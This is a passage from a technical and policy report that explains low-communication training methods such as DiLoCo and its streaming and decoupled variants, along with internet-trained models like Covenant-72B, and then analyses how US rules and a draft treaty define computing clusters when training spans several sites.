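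The main difference is how often the GPUs wait for data to cross the link. The simulation used a separate synchronous exchange for each layer, and combining gradients into larger groups was left for future work. If each exchange waited for a 10-millisecond round trip, a 26-fold slowdown implies that the exchanges would otherwise have been about 0.4 milliseconds apart. The simulation also modeled each site as one very fast GPU running at its theoretical peak speed, which leaves less computing time to hide the delay.

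Papavasileiou and colleagues' result therefore applies to software that waits for many small exchanges, and Nvidia's test shows that 1,000 km is not a general limit. A developer can check whether their software has this problem by adding an artificial delay between two groups of GPUs at one site. If 10 milliseconds of extra round-trip time lengthens each training step by much more than 10 milliseconds, the software is waiting for the link many times per step.

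## Training with less traffic between sites

In the example from the last section, two sites training a 400-billion-parameter model send each other 800 GB every 20 seconds, an average of 320 Gb/s in each direction. Low-communication training reduces this traffic by letting each site take many training steps on its own between exchanges. The best-known family of these methods began with *DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication; Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). Here, each site counts as one replica, even if it trains several synchronized copies of the model internally.

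### The DiLoCo algorithm

Training proceeds in rounds of *H* steps:

1. All replicas start with the same weights.
2. Each replica trains alone on its own share of the text for *H* steps. Its *inner optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into changes of weight, is usually AdamW, the standard choice for language models.
3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The result, the *outer gradient*, gives the direction and distance it has moved.
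4. The replicas average their outer gradients in an all-reduce.
5. An *outer optimizer* treats that average as if it were an ordinary gradient and uses it to update the starting weights.
6. Every replica adopts the updated weights, and the next round begins.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and after *H* steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.96 at the other. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. The simplest outer optimizer subtracts this from 1.00 to get 0.93, the plain average of the two sites. In tests by Douillard, Feng and colleagues, plain averaging performed poorly and Nesterov momentum worked best. Nesterov momentum carries over part of the updates from earlier rounds, so movement in a consistent direction builds up.

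An outer gradient contains one number per weight, like an ordinary gradient, so each exchange is as large as before. But the sites exchange gradients only once every *H* steps, which cuts average traffic by a factor of *H*. With *H* = 100, the two sites in the example would need an average of 3.2 Gb/s instead of 320 Gb/s.

The first tests used eight replicas of a 150-million-parameter model and *H* = 500. DiLoCo reached a perplexity (lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for synchronous training on the same amount of text. A single replica that processed all the text in smaller batches, one after another, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. The largest model in these tests had only 400 million parameters.

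### Why replicas drift apart

In synchronous training, all the gradients in a step are computed from the same weights. In DiLoCo, that is true only of the first step in a round. After that, each replica computes gradients from its own slightly different weights. The longer the round, the less the replicas' weight updates have in common, and the less useful their average may be.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found that the outer gradients of different replicas are almost perpendicular to each other. If *M* perpendicular gradients all have length *R*, their average has length:

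*R* ÷ √*M*

With four replicas, the average of their movements is half as long as each replica's own, and with 16 it is a quarter as long. Some of the movement that cancels out is noise from the particular text each replica saw, so only part of the shortening is lost progress. But the outer optimizer needs new settings whenever the number of replicas changes. Averaging the lengths and directions separately avoids much of this problem. For a two-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas, doing this for most of the weights raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text benchmarks and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image benchmarks.

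With longer rounds, the model loses some quality. In the 2023 tests, raising *H* from 50 to 1,000 steps cut traffic by a factor of 20 and raised perplexity by 2.9 percent. The run on three supercomputers described earlier also used rounds of 1,000 steps but lost far more quality, so a developer has to test the round length on its own model.

### Model size and number of replicas

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with synchronous training at nine model sizes, using *H* = 30. The table shows how much DiLoCo's prediction error (loss) differed from that of synchronous training at four of those sizes.

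| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

More replicas increase the error, and larger models reduce the penalty. With two replicas, DiLoCo overtakes synchronous training at 2.4 billion parameters.

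The first column shows that DiLoCo beats synchronous training even with a single replica, when there are no other replicas to exchange data with. Part of its good performance therefore comes from the outer momentum, which a developer could also use at a single site. Using several replicas instead of one did not reduce the error at any of these sizes.

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. In this study, the loss of synchronous training was proportional to model size to the power of −0.0953, and compute grew with the square of model size. By these relationships, the 1.1 percent penalty for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters is equivalent to losing about 20 percent of the compute, and the penalty for four replicas at 10 billion parameters is equivalent to losing about 6 percent.

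The penalty may not keep shrinking as models grow. For four replicas, it is 0.26 percent at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 percent at 4 billion and 0.29 percent at 10 billion, calculated from the reported losses. (The paper lists 0.18 percent at 4 billion, which does not match its losses of 2.230 and 2.224.) The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to the smaller models imply that the penalty should have disappeared at about 4 billion parameters. They tuned the smaller models extensively but used predicted settings for the two largest, which may explain the difference.

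Two other findings favor DiLoCo at scale. It works well with larger batches than synchronous training does, so a developer can use more GPUs at once. The best outer learning rate, which sets the size of each outer update, depends on the number of replicas and on *H* but hardly at all on model size, so a developer can find it with little compute on a small model.

### Streaming DiLoCo

Plain DiLoCo reduces average traffic but not peak traffic, because the replicas still exchange the whole model at once and stop training until they finish. Charles and colleagues simulated training of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. To keep the GPUs computing 95 percent of the time, synchronous training needed 324 Gb/s. DiLoCo with *H* = 100 needed 34 Gb/s, about a tenth as much, although it sends only a hundredth of the data.

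Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes:

1. **Fragments.** The replicas divide the model into groups of layers and exchange one group at a time on a rotating schedule. Each group still goes *H* steps between exchanges. With 24 layers in groups of three, the peak falls by a factor of eight.
2. **Overlap.** Each replica keeps training while a fragment is in transit and merges the result a few steps later. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent. They recommend no more than five.
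3. **Compression.** The replicas send each value in four bits instead of 16 or more, then add the values up at full precision.

They tested the combination on a one-billion-parameter model with two replicas, *H* = 100 and 250 billion tokens. The replicas exchanged 11 TB over the whole run, compared with 4,418 TB for synchronous training. The longer rounds cut traffic by a factor of 100, and the compression cut it by another factor of four. The final loss was the same as with synchronous training, and the model scored slightly higher on two benchmarks and about two points lower on a third.

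The table applies these methods to the 400-billion-parameter example with a 10 Gb/s link. The last row assumes 25 fragments of 8 GB each, with one due every four steps.

| Method | Sent each way per 100 steps | Average rate needed | Waiting at 10 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 80 TB | 320 Gb/s | About 640 seconds every step |
| DiLoCo, *H* = 100 | 800 GB | 3.2 Gb/s | 640 seconds every 100 steps |
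| The same with four-bit values | 200 GB | 0.8 Gb/s | 160 seconds every 100 steps |
| Streaming DiLoCo with four-bit values | 200 GB | 0.8 Gb/s | None, since a fragment takes 6.4 seconds and a step takes 20 |

A link of 100 Mb/s would still be eight times too slow. DiLoCo also needs about two-thirds more memory than synchronous training, because each replica keeps the starting weights and the outer momentum. With streaming, most of this extra data can stay in ordinary server memory until its fragment is due to be synchronized, which reduces the extra GPU memory to about 2 percent for a 100-billion-parameter model.

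### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still requires every replica to take part in each exchange, so one broken site can stop the others. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, released in April 2026, removes that requirement. Each replica, or *learner*, trains independently, and a central program called the *syncer* merges their work. The syncer runs on CPUs, which fail less often than the training chips. The system works as follows:

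1. After every step, each learner reports how many steps and tokens it has completed, then continues training.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the *quorum*, have reported.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that slower learners can be included. This is the *grace window*.
4. The syncer collects the fragment from those learners, merges the copies and applies the outer optimizer.
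5. It sends the result to all the learners, which replace their own copies of that fragment and carry on.
6. A learner that has been away for a long time copies the weights and optimizer records from a healthy one before it rejoins.

In Google's experiments, the model had 24 fragments and each was due every 24 steps, so one fragment was exchanged at every step and had two steps to arrive. The time available for the grace window was therefore:

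spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to exchange the fragment)

When merging the copies, the syncer weights each learner's copy by the number of tokens the learner has processed since the last merge, multiplied by its tokens per step. A learner that completes half as many steps as the others gets half their weight. A learner that completes every step with only half its chips, and so half its usual batch, gets a quarter of their weight.

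The grace window was essential when Google trained a two-billion-parameter model on eight learners that used two generations of TPU and ran at different speeds. Requiring all eight at every merge left the chips idle 16 percent of the time. A quorum of one removed the idle time, but the average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the syncer often merged work from only one learner. Adding the grace window kept the chips busy and brought the score back to 37.0.

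**Bandwidth.** Google reports that Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gb/s across eight data centers, while synchronous training needs 198 Gb/s. Both figures come from a simulation of a five-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, in which the chips compute 95 percent of the time. The lower figure includes four-bit compression, without which Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gb/s. Four bits seem to be near the limit for this kind of compression, because in a training test they raised the loss by 0.09 percent, while two bits raised it by 32 percent.

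**Useful training time.** Google also simulated failures on 1.2 million chips. Eight learners spent 88 percent of the time on useful training, compared with 27 percent for synchronous training that stops completely after each failure. Elastic training, which drops the affected chips and continues after a short pause, reached 58 percent. This is the fairer comparison because Google already trains Gemini models elastically.

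The simulation also assumes that each chip fails once a year, so the cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had about one failure per GPU every nine and a half years, although the worst rate on Meta's research cluster was close to Google's assumption. At the lower rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 126,000 do in the simulation. The closest case Google simulated has 150,000 chips, and its figures are 98 percent with eight learners, 88 percent with elastic training and 72 percent with neither.

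In the results, a system with eight learners is about as productive as an elastic synchronous system with an eighth as many chips, because each failure interrupts only one learner.

**Quality.** Google compared Decoupled DiLoCo with synchronous training on several versions of its Gemma model. At nine billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for synchronous training, and 55.3 on image benchmarks, against 56.2. At five billion, it was 0.3 points ahead on text and 2.1 behind on images. Longer training may close the gap. At two billion, Decoupled DiLoCo was slightly behind after 26 billion tokens but slightly ahead on both text and images after 1.3 trillion. Adding learners improves reliability but lowers quality somewhat. Going from eight to 16 raised useful time in the failure simulation from 88 to 93 percent, but lowered the two-billion-parameter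 model's image score from 37.6 to 33.6.

Google's 12-billion-parameter run across four US regions used eight learners. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a bandwidth of 2 to 5 Gb/s and training more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods. The paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", since anyone planning a large synchronous run would arrange for more bandwidth. A more useful result is that the eight learners trained at about the same speed as they did in a single data center.

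| Result | What Google tested | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 against 198 Gb/s | Five-billion-parameter model, eight data centers | Simulated |
| 88 against 27 percent useful time | 1.2 million chips | Simulated |
| Scores close to synchronous training | Gemma models with two to nine billion parameters | Measured |
| Scores hold up under frequent failures | Five-billion-parameter model, one trillion tokens | Real training with simulated failures |
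| Little speed lost to distance | 12-billion-parameter model, four US regions | Measured |

### Training over the internet

Google controls its data centers and the links between them, but other groups have trained models on GPUs that belong to many different people and communicate over the public internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run as of March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

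Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The organizers did not choose the participants, so they needed a way to reject bad work. A validator tested a sample of the updates by measuring how much each one improved the model's predictions. If an update helped more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, the validator marked it down, since the participant might have copied someone else's work.

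The run used SparseLoCo, a relative of DiLoCo with much stronger compression. Each participant takes 30 steps alone and then compresses its outer gradient:

1. It divides the values into blocks of 4,096 and keeps only the 64 largest in each block.
2. It sends each of these as two bits for the value and 12 bits for its position.
3. It stores everything it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's outer gradient. A small change that keeps pointing the same way therefore grows until it is large enough to send.

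The third step, called *error feedback*, helps explain how SparseLoCo can send so little data without the damage that Google saw at two bits. Each block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 131,072 at 32 bits per value, which gives the published compression ratio of 146. Compared with the 16-bit gradients in the earlier examples, the ratio is 73. Because each participant also takes 30 local steps between uploads, it uploads over 2,000 times less data than if it sent a full 16-bit gradient at every step.

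Downloads shrink much less, because each participant has to fetch everyone else's update. With 20 participants, each downloads 19 files of about 2 GB, and doubling the number of participants would roughly double the total. In a ring all-reduce, each participant receives at most two full copies of the gradients, however many take part.

Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were computing 94.5 percent of the time. They give limits of 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads per node, but at those speeds the downloads alone would take about ten minutes, much longer than the reported 70 seconds. The figures fit much better if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, which would make the total about 4 Gb/s down and 0.9 Gb/s up, far more than an ordinary home connection provides.

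The table compares the model with INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet by approved participants only, and with two models trained in ordinary clusters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 |
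| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B performs at a similar level to the two centrally trained models, but the comparison doesn't show how much the method reduces quality. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B may have benefited from better training text. Measuring the reduction would require training the same model on the same text in one cluster, which is expensive at this size.

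**Agora** (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) lets people join with much smaller machines than Covenant-72B, which requires every participant to have enough memory for the whole model. Agora splits the model into seven pipeline stages, and each GPU holds only one. Activations then have to cross the internet for every small batch, which is demanding, as the last section showed, so Agora compresses them about a hundredfold. GPUs that hold the same stage average a small fraction of their weights from time to time, without stopping training.

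The resulting model, Pluralis-8B, has 8.6 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Training took 40 days and about 2.6 × 10²² operations, and the training loss stayed close to that of a centrally trained reference model. Contributors supplied 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, which together joined 669 times and left 607 times.

Agora processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a central cluster of H100s. Its published speed and efficiency imply that the pool had the capacity of only about 40 H100s at a time. In tests on a one-billion-parameter model, training got worse when fewer than about 85 percent of the GPUs took part in the averaging, but it recovered once the failing GPUs were removed.

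### How far these methods are from the frontier

Kryś, Sharma and Egan write that low-communication methods can cut traffic between GPUs by a factor of 1,000 or more. If training a 400-billion-parameter model requires only a few gigabits per second between sites, distance hardly matters to a company whose campuses already have links thousands of times faster. Google's training run across four regions supports this, at least for a 12-billion-parameter model.

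Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*. They argue that the problems of mixed hardware, unreliable links and incompatible institutional networks "remain unsolved" at the scale needed to open up training to many institutions. Their tests across several universities used models with no more than one billion parameters.

The published runs are small. The table compares them with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the size of the largest run Epoch AI knew of when it wrote its 10 GW study. Developers rarely publish these figures, so the gap is approximate.

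| Run | Operations | The largest run was bigger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (Agora) | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |
| Google's five-billion-parameter Gemma tests | 3 × 10²² | 17,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, trained synchronously | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 13 |

Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 15 months earlier. At that rate, training runs over the internet would reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about four years, though two runs are a weak basis for a forecast. The main obstacle is the supply of GPUs. Covenant-72B's 20 participants needed as few as 160 GPUs in total, while the largest synchronous production job described earlier used 75,000. Matching that with participants that each have eight GPUs would take more than 9,000 replicas, far more than anyone has shown to work well for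 a large model.

A large AI company with two to four campuses is in a much better position. It would need only a few replicas, each with tens of thousands of GPUs, and tests so far suggest that quality loss is smallest with few replicas and large models. But the controlled comparisons stop at about 10 billion parameters, and no developer appears to have published a frontier-scale run that used DiLoCo. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) describes Google's work as research into using idle chips across its data centers.

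Whether to use DiLoCo also depends on the developer's alternatives. With a 10 Tb/s link, synchronous training loses very little speed, so DiLoCo would risk model quality for little gain unless failures are frequent. Synchronous training of the 400-billion-parameter model over a 10 Gb/s link, however, would be slower on two sites than on one. Even if DiLoCo wasted 20 percent of the compute, two sites using it would do 1.6 times the work of one site.

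## Writing a legal definition of a computing cluster

Governments can regulate AI training through the model or through the hardware. A rule on models is based on the total number of operations used to train one model, in FLOP, wherever the chips are. A rule on clusters is based on the number of operations a group of chips can perform each second, in FLOP/s, and can apply before anyone trains a model on them. But a cluster rule works only if the law makes clear which chips belong to the same group, which is harder when one training run can span several sites.

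The drafter has to decide whether the chips must be in one place, how fast the links between them must be, and how much computing power and memory they must have in total. The drafter also has to decide whose chips count together and whether the definition depends on how the owner uses them.

### Two US definitions

President Biden's order on AI, published as *Executive Order 14110* (2023) in the Federal Register, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. The reports had to give each cluster's location and total computing power. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to machines that met three:

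- They were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
- Together, they had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

"Transitively" means that two machines can belong to the same cluster without a direct link. If A connects to B and B connects to C, all three are in the same cluster.

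In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal kept the 10²⁰ figure but raised the link speed to "greater than 300 Gbit/s" and dropped the single-datacenter condition. In the notice, Commerce invites comments on these "updated" conditions but gives no reason for either change.

The proposal's higher link speed narrows the order's definition, but removing the location condition widens it, possibly to include machines in different cities. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) cited the two link speeds in describing the proposal as having a higher threshold than the order, but that description covers only the first change.

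Neither definition is in force. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order, which the proposal had cited as one of its legal authorities. An online tracker lists the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposed rule whose comment period closed in October 2024. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version.

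### What 10²⁰ operations per second means

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, the threshold is equivalent to:

10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s

The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so half as many chips would be enough. The order does not specify a number format. It also does not specify whether to include *sparsity*, a feature that lets a chip skip some zeros and doubles its advertised speed, or whether multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as one operation or two.

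| Counting method | H100s needed to reach 10²⁰ |
|---|---|
| 16-bit, with multiply-and-add as one operation | 202,000 |
| 16-bit, with multiply-and-add as two | 101,000 |
| 8-bit, with multiply-and-add as two | 51,000 |
| The same, with sparsity | 25,000 |

The Commerce proposal excludes sparsity and counts a multiply-and-add as two operations, which leaves only the two middle rows, but it doesn't specify which of them applies. Since both texts refer to a theoretical maximum, the faster 8-bit format is the more natural reading. The threshold would then depend on chip design. If a new chip could train models in a 4-bit format at 10¹⁶ operations per second, 10,000 of those chips would meet the threshold.

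The number format can determine whether a cluster exceeds the threshold. The 98,304 H100s in Meta's test can together perform 9.7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 16-bit format, just under the threshold, and 1.9 × 10²⁰ in 8-bit format, almost twice the threshold.

A drafter can largely avoid this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, uses this measure and calls it Total Processing Performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either format, because halving the number of bits doubles the speed.

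Any fixed number will also become outdated. Commerce estimated when it published its proposal that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, could perform 2 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second, and that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019. If that continued, a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second would have 1 percent of the largest system's performance by about mid-2029. The order required Commerce to update the conditions regularly, which is easier if the law lets an agency change the number without new legislation.

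### Link speed

"Over 100 Gbit/s" could refer to each link or to the total for each machine, and neither US text specifies which. The difference matters because a multi-plane network divides each GPU's bandwidth among several slower links. No court or agency appears to have settled the question, so the comparison below is an inference from the wording and the network designs described earlier.

| Connection for each GPU | Fastest single link | Over 100 Gbit/s per link? | Over 300 Gbit/s per link? | Over 300 Gbit/s in total? |
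|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 400 Gb/s link | 400 Gb/s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four planes | 200 Gb/s | Yes | No | Yes |
| Eight planes | 100 Gb/s | No | No | Yes |

An eight-plane network can join 131,072 GPUs, enough to exceed the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second if they are H100s. But if the definitions refer to single links, the network falls outside both, because its links run at exactly 100 Gb/s. The NVLink connections inside each server are much faster, but they join too few GPUs to reach the threshold. A four-plane network like the one behind OpenAI's 75,000-GPU job would meet the order's link condition but not the Commerce proposal's.

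Counting each machine's total network speed fits the purpose of the rule better, but "machine" is also ambiguous. A server with eight GPUs and 50 Gb/s per GPU would have 400 Gb/s in total. A drafter could avoid both problems by setting a minimum for the combined speed of all the network links serving each GPU.

A limit on the speed of single links can also give the wrong answer between sites, where total capacity is a better guide. With that limit, two campuses joined by one 400 Gb/s link would count as a single cluster, even though synchronous training of the 400-billion-parameter model over such a link was barely faster than using one site. Campuses joined by a thousand 100 Gb/s links would count as separate clusters, although the combined 100 Tb/s would be easily enough to train that model across them.

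### Location

The order does not define "single datacenter". Meta's 98,304 GPUs were in four buildings. If the buildings count as one data center, their combined computing power exceeds the reporting threshold when measured with 8-bit numbers. Counted separately, each building has only about half the computing power needed, so Meta would not have to report any of them.

The order also used its cluster definition in a planned rule that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers training certain large models. Until Commerce chose other criteria, a model counted only if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and trained on a cluster in a single data center that met the other two conditions. If a customer split a run between two data centers with 90,000 H100s each, the chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 16 days at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. But neither site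 would meet the 10²⁰ condition if its capacity were measured at 16-bit speed, so the cloud company would not have to report the customer.

Removing the location condition, as Commerce proposed, creates the opposite problem. Large cloud companies connect their data centers with links faster than 300 Gb/s. If those links count, a company's whole network could be one cluster, including a site with only a few hundred GPUs. The proposal may not go that far, because its regulatory text still requires "data center networking", and a company could argue that a 1,000 km link between regions doesn't qualify. But the discussion earlier in the same notice refers only to "networking", which supports the broader reading.

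Researchers who count clusters have had to make the same choice. Pilz and colleagues considered four definitions:

1. **Chips in a single building.** This misses systems that span several well-connected buildings.
2. **Chips on a single campus.** They chose this one.
3. **Chips within a fixed distance,** such as two or five miles. They did not know the exact location of most systems.
4. **Any system that can train a large model,** at any distance. Public reports almost never give enough detail about the network to check this.

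Even with the campus definition, they could not tell whether 20 of the systems in their data spanned several campuses, and they thought eight others probably did. A government that can demand site plans and network diagrams doesn't have this difficulty, so the reasons they gave for rejecting the last two options are weaker for a law than for a dataset.

Epoch AI still uses a similar definition for its database of GPU clusters. It includes chips on "a continuous campus without significant physical separation", even if they lack a fast network. Pilz and colleagues also included such systems because an owner can upgrade the network later, usually for 10 to 20 percent of the system's total cost. This is a good argument against making link speed a legal condition, since an owner with slow links could stay off the register and then upgrade them shortly before a training run.

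Epoch AI used to require a system to have at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest known cluster at the time the system began operating, so the minimum rose as the largest clusters grew. For systems built after 2024, the minimum is fixed at the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. A moving threshold would keep a law focused on the largest clusters, but owners would have trouble knowing in advance whether the law applied to them.

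The term "H100-equivalent" also needs a definition. Epoch AI divides a system's highest speed in 8-, 16- or 32-bit format by the H100's 8-bit speed, while the draft treaty uses Total Processing Performance. For a chip that runs no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit format, Epoch AI's method gives half the treaty's figure. Epoch AI warns that its figure is imprecise, which is acceptable in research but not in a rule with penalties.

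### Ownership and use

The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster to report it. This works when one company owns all the chips, but a developer could instead rent 60,000 H100s from each of two cloud companies and train one model on all of them. If performance is counted at 16-bit precision, neither cloud company has a reportable cluster, and the developer could argue that it does not possess the chips. Two owners who connect their halves of a data center could make a similar argument. A law can prevent this by counting all the chips that a company and its affiliates own, control or have the right to use.

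Commerce's proposal covers US citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. A US company would therefore have to report a cluster it owned abroad. The list doesn't mention companies formed abroad, even those with chips in the United States.

Both US texts use the speed at which a cluster could train a model in theory, so a cluster that only answers users' questions still counts. This makes the rule simpler to apply, because an owner can switch chips between the two tasks without buying anything. It also means that the number of reported clusters is a poor measure of how much training is taking place. The Commerce proposal would have given the government some warning, because owners would have had to report clusters they planned to acquire or develop within six months.

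### The draft treaty's definition

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their treaty would require states to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. A group of chips qualifies if it has more computing power than 16 H100s or more memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 GB. The chips count as one group if any of these is true:

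- They are in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between their servers is over 25 Gbit/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would qualify, as would a single rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. The computing threshold is about 6,300 times lower than the one in the US texts when both use 16-bit numbers, because the treaty has a different purpose. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the thresholds are meant to exclude most household and personal use.

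Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers. But low-communication training can work with less than 1 Gbit/s between sites. The third condition covers such a run because it depends on what the chips do together, not on link speed.

**Memory.** An earlier version of the treaty, *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It, limited only computing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this was not enough because a developer could spread thousands of GPUs over many small sites, each below the threshold. Training one model on them was already a violation, but if inspectors found one site, its operator could deny that it was part of anything larger.

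A limit on memory makes this harder because, in the basic form of low-communication training, each site has to hold the whole model. Nvidia's older A100 has the same 80 GB of memory as an H100 but only about a third of the speed. Fifty A100s would stay just below the limit on computing power and have 4,000 GB of memory, but the memory limit allows only 16. The earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 implies 20 bytes per parameter, so the memory limit reduces the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from about 200 billion parameters to 64 billion. A developer could get around this by dividing the model between sites, as Agora did, but the sites would then have to exchange data far more often.

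The treaty also forbids states to split up or reassign a group of chips so that it no longer qualifies as a cluster. Smaller groups can stay outside declared facilities only if nobody combines them, moves them between sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training. Neither US definition includes such a rule.

The treaty's definition doesn't require a common owner, which would cause problems in a national law. If three unrelated companies each keep one eight-GPU server in the same rented data center, the servers are "physically co-located" and together have more than 16 H100s. Counting them together may be acceptable in a treaty that places the duty on states, but a law that fined owners would have to specify which company was responsible.

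The total-bandwidth condition is also unclear. If it adds up the connections of every server in a network, 300 homes with 100 Mbit/s each would exceed the 25 Gbit/s threshold. If it applies to each pair of servers, the same homes would be far below the threshold.

### Four test cases

Each case below has 120,000 H100s, which can perform 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 16-bit format:

- **One building** contains all the chips, with 400 Gb/s links.
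- **A campus** has four connected buildings with 30,000 chips each.
- **Two regions** have 60,000 chips each and are 1,000 km apart. Many 800 Gb/s links join them.
- **Eight islands** have 15,000 chips each. They exchange data over 10 Gb/s links once every 100 training steps.

The table shows whether each definition treats all 120,000 chips as one cluster, using 16-bit counting for the US texts.

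| Definition | One building | Campus | Two regions | Eight islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes | Only if the campus is a "single datacenter" | No | No |
| Commerce proposal | Yes | Yes | Only if long links are "data center networking" | No |
| Draft treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they work together |
| Epoch AI's database | Yes | Yes | No, two clusters | No, eight clusters |

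With 8-bit counting, each of the two regions would exceed the order's threshold by itself. The owner would have to report both, but the order would not require the owner to disclose that they could train one model together. The islands would still fall outside both US definitions, since each can perform only 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Each island is far above the treaty's 16-H100 limit, so states would have to declare it even if it never exchanged data with the others.

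### Rules that count training compute

A rule on models applies in the same way in all four cases if the training run is the same. The European Union and California both take this approach. According to the introduction to Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets transparency and incident-reporting rules for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

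| Rule | Model threshold (FLOP) | Cluster threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center | Revoked |
| Commerce proposal | 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁰ operations per second | Apparently never final |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Law |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | None | Law |
| Draft treaty | 10²² for monitoring, 10²⁴ for prohibition | Computing power or memory of more than 16 H100s | Proposal |

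The order and the Commerce proposal also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, though Commerce planned to handle those models in a separate survey.

A drafter who wants both kinds of rule can work out which cluster threshold matches a given model threshold:

cluster threshold = model threshold ÷ (training time in seconds × utilization)

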